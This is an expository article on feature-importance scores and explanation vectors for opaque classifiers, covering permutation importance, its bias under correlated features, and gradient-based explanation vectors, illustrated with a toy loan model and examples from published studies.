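# Feature-Importance Scores and Explanation Vectors for Opaque Classifiers

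## Opaque classifiers and three questions about their features

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or tissue scans into tumour and no tumour. Many of the most accurate classifiers are too large or complex for anyone to follow their decisions by inspecting them. Feature-importance scores and explanation vectors are attempts to explain these decisions. They assign each quantity the classifier receives a number that represents how much it matters, either to the model as a whole or to a single decision.

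Each of those quantities is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel, or the count of a word in an email. Engineers train a classifier by running an algorithm that adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit examples whose correct classes are already known. The trained model takes an input x, a list of feature values, and usually returns a *class probability*, written p(x). With two classes, one number is enough because the other class has probability 1 − p(x).

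A classifier turns a probability into a decision using a *decision threshold*, the probability above which it outputs the positive class. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, compares estimating the probability and making the decision to estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's default threshold is 0.5, which is often a poor choice according to the guide. A physician looking for tumours would want a much lower threshold because missing a cancer is worse than doing an extra test, and in the guide's insurance example the best threshold is about 0.02. The tuned insurance classifier and the default one give identical probabilities but label some cases differently. Most feature scores describe p(x), or some quantity underlying it, and do not take the threshold into account.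 Such a score could fully explain a probability of 0.38 without explaining why 0.38 led to a refusal.

### What makes a model opaque

A short decision tree is about as readable as a classifier gets. It applies a sequence of tests to features ("is income above this amount?"), and each path from top to bottom is a rule that a person can state. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) fit a tree that predicts household income from the 2022 General Social Survey in the United States, and four sentences describe it completely. They then used boosting, which trains many trees in turn, each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The resulting ensemble had 500 trees of depth six, and writing it out would take 32,000 rules. On data outside the training set, the single tree explained 28% of the variation in income and the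 ensemble explained 55%. These models predict a number rather than a class, but the contrast between the readable tree and the more accurate ensemble carries over to classifiers.

The gain in accuracy is large, but the model is no longer readable. Liu and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave random forests, another kind of tree ensemble, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Their own method offers a less extreme trade-off. It extracted ten rules from the 500 trees, and those rules still explained 50% of the variation.

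Length is not the only thing that makes ensembles hard to interpret. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is for a computer to answer exact questions about a model, such as how few features would have to change to flip a given decision. An algorithm can answer this quickly for a single tree, but the paper lists the problem as NP-complete for an ensemble of trees, so every known algorithm can take impossibly long as the model grows. Keeping the number of trees small helps, but shrinking the individual trees does not. These are worst-case results about computing time, so they bear only indirectly on what a person can understand.

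Kernel machines, a family that includes the support vector machine, are opaque for a different reason. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, the work that introduced explanation vectors, write the output of such a machine as

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, the function k measures how similar each one is to the new input, and αᵢ and b are learned numbers. The weights belong to examples. A credit model of this type might hold ten thousand weights for ten thousand past borrowers and no weight at all for income, which enters only through the similarity between the new applicant and each old one. Neural networks do have weights on their features, but the weighted sums pass through layer after layer of further weights and nonlinear functions. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook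 on interpretable machine learning, puts the count at up to millions of multiplications for one prediction.

Whether a model is opaque depends on its size as well as its family. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes testing whether a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A deep tree and a linear model with thousands of features both fail this test, while a small enough neural network might do better than either. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same test to decision trees by capping their depth. Some lenders have preferred readable models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for training its credit models by logistic regression, which gives each feature one visible weight.

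### Explanations computed after training

Anyone who wants both the accuracy of the large model and some account of its behaviour has to settle for a *post-hoc explanation*, one computed after training without changing the model. Such an explanation gives only a limited understanding. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls this understanding functional because it relates outputs to inputs without describing the model's inner workings.

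Some post-hoc methods are *model-agnostic*. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a forest, a kernel machine or a neural network. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for this approach because engineers can choose the most accurate model available and later replace it without making people learn a new explanation format. They also concede that where the law or ethics demands an exact explanation, an opaque model may be unacceptable however good the explanation method is. Other post-hoc methods need access to the model's internals, most often its derivatives.

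Scores can also be divided into *global* scores, which describe the model over a whole dataset, and *local* scores, which describe its output for one input. Baehrens and colleagues show why the difference matters with a toy classifier that uses a point's two coordinates to decide whether it belongs to a triangle. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, and a global score would correctly reflect that. But along two of the triangle's edges, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, and both matter only along the third edge and at the corners. Global scores are usually called *feature importance* and local scores *feature attribution*, though usage varies. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, uses "local" for the effect of a tiny change and "global" for an effect measured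 against a reference input, even when both concern a single prediction.

### A loan decision small enough to check

Suppose a lender's model uses three features. Income, x1, is a multiple of the amount the lender requires, so that x1 = 1 means exactly enough. Savings, x2, are in some fixed unit. The payment record, x3, is 1 if clean and 0 otherwise. The model computes a score

f = min(x1, 1) + x2·x3

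and turns it into an approval probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(f − 1.5))).

The lender approves when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when f is above 1.5. Two applicants come in.

| Applicant | Income x1 | Savings x2 | Record x3 | Score f | Probability p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.62 | approved |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | refused |

This model stands in for an opaque one, but its formula is known, so anyone can check a feature score against it. Two of its quirks are common in real classifiers and cause most of the problems.

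One is *saturation*. Income counts only up to the required amount, and beyond that the term min(x1, 1) stays at 1. Both applicants earn twice the required amount, so the output would not change if either lost a quarter of that income or doubled it.

The other is an *interaction*: savings and payment record are multiplied together, so each has an effect only when the other is nonzero. B has the same savings as A, but they add nothing to f, which would still be 1 if B's savings rose tenfold. Nobody with x3 = 0 can get this loan, because income alone adds at most 1 and approval requires more than 1.5. The formula also approves a person with a clean record, savings of 1.6 and no income, which the lender may not have intended.

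### Three meanings of "importance"

The question "Is income important in this model?" has no single answer, and much of the confusion about feature scores comes from assuming that it does. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, observe that people use importance scores both globally and locally, and both to explain a model and to find plausible causes in the data. They show that some of the properties one would want across these uses are incompatible. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, suggest distinguishing the meanings of importance by asking what a score of zero would signify. Three meanings cover most of the scores in use.

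**How much does the model's accuracy depend on the feature?** Answering this question requires inputs and outcomes for a population, in this case a file of past borrowers and whether they repaid. It can't be answered for applicant A alone. Raskutti and colleagues give one exact version, the lowest expected error achievable without the feature minus the lowest achievable with it, so zero means that dropping the feature does not raise the lowest achievable error. Other versions keep the trained model as it is and shuffle one feature's values. The answer can change with the population even when the model does not. If every applicant earned at least the required amount, the lender could shuffle incomes among them without changing the model's accuracy, even though its formula includes income. Global importance scores, such as permutation importance, measure this kind of dependence.

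The **sensitivity** question is whether a small change in the feature would move this output, and in which direction. It concerns one input and the inputs close to it. For A, slightly more savings would raise the probability, but slightly more income would not change it. For B, slightly more savings would not change it either. Explanation vectors and the saliency maps that highlight pixels in an image both measure sensitivity, because both are based on the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature.

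**Contribution** is how much of an output is due to each feature, compared with some reference. An applicant with A's savings and record but no income would have a score of 1 and be refused. Compared with that reference, A's income contributed a good deal to the approval, even though a small change in it would have had no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a function of the same shape, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, to show that the gradient can be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole change in output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are the main methods for measuring contributions.

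Local surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the classifier's outputs around one input. They measure something between sensitivity and contribution, depending on how wide a neighbourhood they sample and how they represent the features.

People most easily confuse sensitivity with contribution, since both give a list of numbers for one decision. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. The gradient can be used to answer "what makes this image more/less a car?", while most people looking at the picture want to know what makes it a car at all. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which discusses climate and weather applications, notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output. According to *Towards better understanding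 of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the two converge only when the model is linear.

A contribution also depends on the reference, or *baseline*, that someone chooses. If the baseline is an applicant who earns exactly the required amount, A's income contributes nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions of this kind, and recommends reporting the baseline along with the scores.

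The accuracy question can also have a different answer from the other two. Raskutti and colleagues describe a dataset in which two columns are identical and the model averages them. An engineer could delete either column and retrain without losing accuracy, so neither is needed by that standard. Yet the trained model's output changes whenever one of the columns changes alone.

All three meanings concern the model and its data, and none of them is causal. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A faithful feature score would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but anyone who read the score causally would have drawn the dangerous conclusion that asthma protects patients.

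### Two audiences

The people who read feature scores fall roughly into two groups. The first is engineers, who build, check and repair models. They have the data and can run the model as often as they like, and they mostly want to know whether it has learned something sensible or picked up an accidental pattern in the training set. The second is non-experts who use a model's output or are affected by it, such as the loan officer who sees "refuse" on a screen and applicant B.

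In practice, the scores have been used mainly by engineers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, found that most organisations' deployments of explanation methods served machine-learning engineers debugging the model, not the people it affected. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, repeats that finding in its review of earlier work. It also cites another study's warning that data scientists often trust these tools too much and misuse them, so technical training does not guarantee that people will interpret the scores correctly.

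Users also differ widely in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. An engineer who doubts a score for the loan model can test it by changing an input and running the model again. B cannot run the model, and has only one refusal and whatever the lender chooses to print in the letter.

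## Global importance: how much accuracy depends on a feature

*Permutation importance*, the global score that comes from shuffling one feature's values, dates from 2001, when Breiman, in *Random Forests*, needed a way to look inside forests that were too large to read. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained model on examples with known outcomes and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one column of the data, say income, so that each applicant gets another applicant's income and keeps everything else.
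3. Run the same model on the altered data and record the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

For feature j and n examples, one shuffle gives

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

where yᵢ is the true outcome of example i, f is the model, x̃ᵢ is the example with its shuffled value of feature j, and L is the *loss*, a penalty for a wrong prediction such as the squared error. After the shuffle, the column still holds the same values in the same proportions, but they carry no information about the outcome. The method is model-agnostic, and it is cheap because nobody has to retrain anything.

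A feature's importance score depends on the choice of loss. Breiman originally counted misclassified examples. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a commercial implementation, Breiman and Cutler retracted that in 2003 because the count was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. Suppose a shuffle lowers the repayment probability of a borrower who did repay from 0.62 to 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the borrower is still classified correctly, so the error count doesn't change, but the margin drops from 0.24 to 0.02.

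The score also depends on the data used to compute it. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the examples, and Breiman measured errors only on the examples outside that sample, so memorising the training examples does not improve a tree's measured accuracy. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) take the share of left-out examples that each tree classifies correctly before the shuffle, subtract the share it classifies correctly afterwards, and average the differences over all trees.

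Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this recipe into a general definition, which they call *model reliance*. It is the ratio of the model's "switched" loss to its ordinary expected loss, or alternatively the difference between them. The switched loss is the expected loss when an example's value for the feature comes from a different, independently drawn example. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the expected loss, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1 if a model has learned a relationship backwards and so does better when the feature is scrambled. Fisher and colleagues average over every pairing of one example's feature value with another example's remaining data, so their result does not depend on a single random shuffle, as Breiman's does.

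Tree models also have a quicker score that needs no shuffling. As a tree grows, it splits the training examples into groups that are as pure as possible, meaning close to a single class. The usual measure of impurity for two classes is the Gini index, 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one class. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group. *Impurity importance* adds up the reductions in impurity from all the splits on a feature, giving more weight to splits that affect more examples. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, call such measures simple and fast but biased in favour of features with many possible split points. A tree can split an account number in thousands of places, some of which will separate good borrowers from bad ones by chance, but it can split a yes-or-no feature in only one place. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in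 *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, had already warned that forest scores are unreliable when features differ in scale or in number of categories. Nembrini and colleagues' corrected version removes the bias caused by the number of categories and is almost as fast as the original.

### Two copies of the same feature

Permutation importance gives strange results for identical columns like those in the example from Raskutti and colleagues. Suppose the target y equals x1, and x2 is a copy of x1. Both features have a variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error. Model A predicts x1 and ignores x2. Model B predicts the average, (x1 + x2)/2. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every real example, both models make the same, correct predictions.

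Now shuffle x1. Model A predicts some other example's value, x1′, and its error is x1′ − x1. The squared difference between two independent values with variance 1 averages 1 + 1 = 2, so the importance of x1 is 2. Shuffling x2 has no effect on A. Model B still has one correct copy, so its error is only (x1′ − x1)/2, and the square of that averages 2/4 = 0.5. The same happens when x2 is the shuffled column. (These are differences in loss. The ratio is undefined here because the original loss is zero.)

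Refitting without x1 gives a score of 0, because the new model can use x2 instead. A third method, *conditional permutation*, shuffles x1 only among examples with the same x2. In this dataset those examples also have the same x1, so shuffling changes nothing and the score is again 0.

| Method | Model A (x1, x2) | Model B (x1, x2) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | How much does this trained model rely on this column? |
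| Refitting without the feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | How much accuracy would retraining without this column cost? |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | How much does this trained model rely on information that only this column holds? |

All of these numbers are correct. A lender deciding whether to stop paying for a column of credit data should refit without it, and a score of 0 means the lender can save the money. But if model A is already in use and the supplier of x1 starts sending bad data, the predictions become worthless, and only the shuffling score of 2 shows this risk. Fisher and colleagues note that refitting compares two different models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. They call the result *algorithm reliance* because the two models share a training algorithm.

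Two zeros from refitting do not mean that both columns can be deleted. Shuffling can also understate the combined importance of a group of features. If a model averages ten identical copies of a feature, shuffling one of them gives a score of 2/100, or 0.02, even though the ten columns together supply the whole prediction. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organs and survival after transplants, notes that scores can be low when different combinations of features support the same prediction, and cites an example from prostate cancer genetics. Shuffling all the copies together, so that they stay identical, gives the group a score of 2 in both models A and B.

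A and B are also only two of infinitely many perfect models. Any model of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 makes the same predictions on real data, and shuffling x1 gives it a score of 2w². With w = 10, the score is 200. Training could produce any of these models, so the ranking of features could change with each retraining. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance among all models of a chosen type that predict about as well as a reference model. They call this range *model class reliance*. In the duplicate example, the range has no upper limit unless the engineer restricts the size of the weights.

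Researchers can use the range to study a model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They looked at models that imitated the COMPAS scores fairly well and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. The argument assumes that at least one of the imitations relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

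### Off-data inputs

Models A and B differ only where x1 and x2 disagree, which never happens in the real data, so the whole gap between their shuffling scores comes from inputs that the shuffle created. These inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, are called *off-data inputs*. Shuffling creates many of them whenever features are *collinear*, meaning so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another.

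Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, describe a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a later version of the paper by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, repeats the case against shuffling features this way.

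To test how much damage this does, Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 each had a weight of 1, x6 had a weight of 0, and x7 to x10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All ten were uniform between 0 and 1, and only x1 and x2 were ever correlated. They compared random forests, small neural networks and linear models, using 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions.

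With no correlation, the linear models, forests and networks all ranked the features correctly. When the correlation between x1 and x2 was 0.9, the linear models still got the order right, but the forests and networks ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same weight, and often above x9, which has a larger one. In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the weights of x1 and x2 to 0.8 and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000. More data fixed the ranking when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data helped, but x1 and x2 still ranked too high.

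A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on x1, and x2 is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The training points lie along the diagonal of a square, while the shuffled points fill the whole square, including two corners with almost no training points. In those corners, a tree predicts the average of a nearby group of training points, which may come from the low or high end of the diagonal depending on how the tree split the data. Predictions there therefore change with x2 as well as x1, so x2 looks important. In neural networks, the scores are inflated for a different reason. Networks trained on the same problem disagree more with each other the farther they predict from the data, and these fluctuations raise the scores.

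Strobl and colleagues had found a second cause in how forests grow. At a tree's first split, a useless feature that is correlated with a useful one predicts the class almost as well as the useful one. Many trees therefore split on the useless feature, and shuffling it makes their predictions less accurate.

The bias can affect practical decisions. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by the standard forest score but low when they shuffled it and retrained the model before measuring the error. An engineer who selected only the top features by the standard score might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

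### Repairs, and a test for when they are needed

Hooker and Mentch recommend measuring importance without making the model extrapolate beyond the data, either by conditional permutation or by retraining after removing or shuffling the feature. In their simulation, these methods ranked the features in the same order, and all of them gave x1 and x2 lower scores once the two were correlated. The sizes of the scores still differ by method. Suppose again that the target equals x1, but x2 now has a correlation of 0.9 with x1 instead of being an exact copy. Their formulas for linear models then give a score of 2 for ordinary shuffling, 0.38 for conditional permutation and 0.19 for refitting without x1. Refitting gives half the score of conditional permutation because the new model can estimate the missing x1 from x2, while the old model uses a wrong value of x1 as if it were correct.

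Each alternative needs at least one extra model, either a retrained predictor or a model of how the features depend on each other. Exact conditional permutation requires examples that match on all the other features, and almost none exist when many features are continuous. Strobl and colleagues instead shuffle within regions defined by the forest's splits. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) added a threshold that moves the score closer to the conditional or the ordinary version.

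An approximation from Fisher and colleagues predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, but this can still produce impossible values. To address this, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, first convert every feature to a bell-curve scale according to the rank of its values. They then shuffle the prediction errors on that scale and convert the results back, which keeps the shuffled values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the altered data follow the same distribution as the original if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, which means that they are jointly normal on the bell-curve scale. A second version of their method replaces the feature with a *knockoff*, an artificial feature generated to have the same relationships with the other features as the original.

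A rerun of Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation again used 2,000 examples and 50 repetitions. The correct conditional score for x1 and x2 is 0.167 when they are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. Even at a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gave scores near 0.167 for linear models and networks, and higher scores for forests. Both repairs gave scores close to 0.033 for linear models and networks, but their scores for forests varied more. Another index, which moves each feature only a short distance from its real value, did not recover the correct scores.

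The differences are larger on real data. The Boston housing dataset has 506 entries, with 13 features for predicting house values. The best of Borgonovo and colleagues' three models was a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, which explained about 92% of the variation on test data. Ordinary shuffling gave the zoning feature an importance of about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so with zoning shuffled, the model did far worse than guessing the average price for every house. With the bell-curve method, zoning's score fell to 0.72 and the local crime rate's score fell from 95 to 0.65. Highway access and property tax became the most important features. The random forest's scores changed much less.

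This reverses the pattern in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, where the linear model was safe because the true relationship was linear, so it extrapolated correctly. A regression with interactions can produce enormous values away from its training data, while a forest can only average outcomes it has already seen. Extrapolation can distort the scores of any type of model. The repairs also give different scores. Knockoffs reduced the zoning score only to 54, and nobody knows the true value for real houses. The proofs for both methods assume that the features follow a Gaussian copula, which rules out yes-or-no features such as the payment record in the loan example.

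Repairs take time, so it would help to know when ordinary shuffling is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a test for random forests in *TRIP*. A tree bases its prediction on the training examples in the *leaf*, or final group, where an input lands. If those examples are far from the input, the tree is extrapolating. Before training, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers, which is independent of the rest of the data. They shuffle each feature in turn and check whether the inputs end up farther from their leaf examples than after shuffling the random column. A low p-value means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the extra distance.

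Their first simulation had 500 examples and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. They generated the data ten times and shuffled each feature 25 times per dataset. Most p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for the independent features was well above 0.5. The test also detected dependence between two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of the same random angle. In a third simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent features last, whereas conditional permutation ranked them first. The p-values correctly identified the scores of the other six features as unreliable.

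The test relies on distances, which become uninformative when there are many features. With at most 150 examples, it began to miss dependent features well before the number of features reached the thousands typical of genetic data. For a prostate cancer dataset, Foote and Krizanc had to reduce 12,600 genes to 630 and compress those into seven combined features, and the 34 test patients were still too few for a firm answer. They also treated conditional permutation as the correct answer when judging ordinary shuffling, which assumes that the engineer wants to ask the conditional question.

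That assumption is open to dispute. Strobl and colleagues defend it with a study in which hospitals with more surgical complications also had more deaths. The link disappeared once researchers took into account how ill the patients were, because hospitals with many severe cases have more of both. A conditional score would rate complications as nearly useless for predicting deaths once severity is known. That suits a researcher looking for influences, but someone with no data on severity could still predict deaths from complications. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, calls high scores for merely correlated features "not outright wrong". Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) compared the two kinds of score in simulations in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. Ordinary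 scores inflated the correlated features, conditional scores sometimes inflated the uncorrelated ones, and neither pattern matched the formula that generated the data.

### Direction and cancellation

Even a perfectly measured importance score leaves out the direction of an effect. Fisher and colleagues show that a treatment can be important for predicting an outcome even if its average effect is zero, as long as it helps some people more than others. For example, a treatment might raise an outcome by 1 for half of all patients and lower it by 1 for the other half. A random half of each group receives it, and a model predicts every outcome correctly. Shuffling the treatment column gives half the patients the wrong treatment status, and the model makes a squared error of 1 for each of them, so the importance is 0.5. The importance would also be 0.5 if the treatment raised everyone's outcome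 by 1 or lowered everyone's by 1.

Changes in loss can cancel as well. Suppose a cruder model predicts an increase of 1 for every treated patient. For the patients whom the treatment helps, shuffling raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.5. For those it harms, shuffling lowers the error from 2 to 1.5. The overall importance is 0, although the model's prediction for every patient depends entirely on the treatment.

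Global scores that average the sizes of Shapley values, which are local scores, also lose the direction. Engineers often recover the direction with a *partial dependence plot*, which sets a feature to the same value for everyone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. For the accurate treatment model, this plot is flat because the increases and decreases cancel. Drawing a separate line for each patient shows half the lines going up and half going down. But both plots can combine a person's other features with a value that person could never have, so Hooker and Mentch's objection to off-data inputs also applies to them.

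## Explanation vectors: the gradient of the class probability

An *explanation vector* describes each feature's effect on the prediction for a single input, including the direction of that effect. Baehrens and colleagues define it as the gradient of the class probability. A global score averages over all inputs, so it cannot show that a treatment helps one patient and harms another. Calculating an explanation vector doesn't require the true outcome, so an engineer can use it to explain both right and wrong decisions.

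With two classes, where p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class, the explanation vector of an input x₀ is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀.

This is Definition 2 in their paper. Entry j is the slope of p when feature j changes and all the others stay fixed. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability of the positive class, and the entry's absolute value gives the rate. The vector points in the direction in which p rises fastest. The negated vector points towards the other class, which is more useful if the model has already predicted the positive class.

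Applicant A from the loan example has an approval probability of 0.62. The curve that turns the score f into a probability has slope p(1 − p), which is 0.235 for A. The score, min(x1, 1) + x2·x3, has slope 0 in income because A earns more than the required amount. Its slope is x3 = 1 in savings and x2 = 1 in the payment record. Multiplying these slopes by 0.235 gives the vector (0, 0.235, 0.235). An extra 0.1 units of savings would raise A's probability by about 0.023.

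Definition 1 is more general and more theoretical. It covers any number of classes and starts from the *Bayes classifier* g\*, an ideal classifier that knows the true probabilities and always picks the most probable class. Its explanation vector is

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g\*(x₀) | X = x) at x = x₀,

the gradient of the probability that the true class Y is *not* the predicted one. A positive entry now means that increasing the feature makes the current decision less likely. The two definitions therefore have opposite signs when the model predicts the positive class and the same sign when it predicts the negative class. Treating the loan model's probabilities as the true ones gives these vectors:

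| Applicant | Decision | Gradient of approval probability (Definition 2) | Gradient of probability of the other decision (Definition 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | approved | (0, 0.235, 0.235) | (0, −0.235, −0.235) |
| B | refused | (0, 0, 0.235) | (0, 0, 0.235) |

Anyone who reads such a vector needs to know which definition produced it. Under Definition 1, A's savings have a negative entry even though they help A.

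### Calculating the gradient for a Gaussian process

Kernel machines have no weights for features, but differentiating them produces a number for each one. Baehrens and colleagues demonstrate this with a *Gaussian process classifier*, which estimates a hidden score f(x) for each input along with a variance v(x) that expresses its uncertainty about that score. As in other kernel machines, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k measures similarity to training example xᵢ. A common choice is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²), which shrinks with distance. The slope of f in feature j is then

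∂f/∂xⱼ = −2w Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ).

Training examples with positive weights pull the explanation vector towards themselves, those with negative weights push it away, and nearby examples have the most influence. If the nearby examples with positive weights all have higher incomes than the applicant, the vector's entry for income will tend to be positive.

The model converts the score to a probability by p = Φ(f/√(1 + v)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By the chain rule,

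∇p = φ(f/√(1 + v)) · [∇f/√(1 + v) − f∇v/(2(1 + v)^(3/2))],

where φ is the normal bell curve. The first term in the brackets comes from changes in the score. The second comes from changes in uncertainty: as v grows, the probability moves towards 0.5 even if the score stays the same. Fitting the model requires an approximation, but once it is fitted, the formula gives its gradient exactly.

That convenience depends on using Φ. *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models* (Seitz, 2022) uses the logistic curve instead and has to approximate the average gradient. For Gaussian processes that predict a number, Seitz also obtains a variance for each entry of the explanation vector, because the derivative of a Gaussian process is another Gaussian process. An engineer can use these variances to see how uncertain each estimated slope is.

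### Imitating a classifier that gives only labels

Many classifiers output a label without a probability. A support vector machine calculates a number before choosing the label, but the gradient of that number can mislead. Suppose the machine has one positive training example at 1 and one negative example at −1, and its output is exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²). This output fades to zero away from the examples, falling from 0.37 at x = 2 to 0.02 at x = 3. The gradient at x = 3 therefore suggests that moving further from the negative example makes the input less positive. Converting the output to a probability with a rising S-shaped curve would not change the gradient's direction.

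Baehrens and colleagues get around this by building a second classifier that imitates the first and has a usable gradient. They use a *Parzen window*, which estimates the probability of a class from the labels of nearby points:

1. Run the original classifier g on the training points and record the labels it assigns.
2. At any input x, give each training point the weight k(x − xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), so that close points count more.
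3. Estimate the probability of class c as the total weight of the points that g labelled c, divided by the total weight of all points.
4. Choose the width σ that makes the imitation disagree with g on as few test points as possible.

Definition 3 is the gradient of the imitation's probability for "not the class that g predicted". Their formula for it is long, but it rearranges to

ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q)(m_other − m_same)/σ².

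Here q is the imitation's probability that the input z does not belong to its predicted class, m_same is the weighted average of the training points that share z's label, and m_other is the weighted average of the rest. The vector points from the local centre of one group to that of the other.

The explanation vector can depend heavily on the width σ. Suppose g labels an applicant with savings of 2 as refused, and the training data contain one refused applicant with savings of 1 and one approved applicant with savings of 4. With σ = 1, the two training applicants have weights of 0.61 and 0.14, q is 0.18, and the explanation vector is about 0.45. With σ = 0.5, the vector shrinks to 0.03. The imitation matches g's label at both widths, so matching labels is a weak check on the gradient.

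Baehrens and colleagues saw a similar effect with a support vector machine trained on toy data. The width that best matched the machine's labels, 0.00069, gave useful vectors at the class boundaries and zero vectors everywhere else. A width of 0.1 gave vectors inside each region that pointed towards the other class, while a width of 1 gave some that pointed the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues suggest that a width of 0.1 may be more useful in practice, although it follows the original classifier less closely. Since the method uses only labels, two classifiers that agree on every label get identical vectors, even if they work differently inside.

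### Flowers, digits and mutagenic compounds

The first experiment used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*. It labelled each flower based on the four most similar flowers in a training set of 100, and mislabelled 4 of the other 50. The explanation vectors came from a Parzen window approximation of this classifier, with a width of 0.26.

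Petal length and width mattered most, but in opposite directions for the two species in the combined class. *Setosa* petals are smaller than *versicolor* petals, and *virginica* petals are larger. Averaging the signed entries over the combined class would have partly cancelled them out.

The second experiment used handwritten 2s and 8s, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels, so every explanation vector had 256 entries and could be displayed as an image. A support vector machine trained on 47 twos and 53 eights made no training errors and misclassified 5% of 100 test digits. The Parzen imitation disagreed with it on 2% of the test digits. To interpret the vectors, Baehrens and colleagues changed each digit in equal steps along its vector. Some 2s turned into 8s as the missing strokes appeared, but some 8s never became 2s, probably because they lay inside the group of 8s. One training "two" was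 really a dash included by mistake, and its vector showed which strokes to add and remove.

The vectors were less distinct for the test digits than for the training digits. The evidence is also only visual, since nobody measured how often the support vector machine or a human reader misclassified a changed digit.

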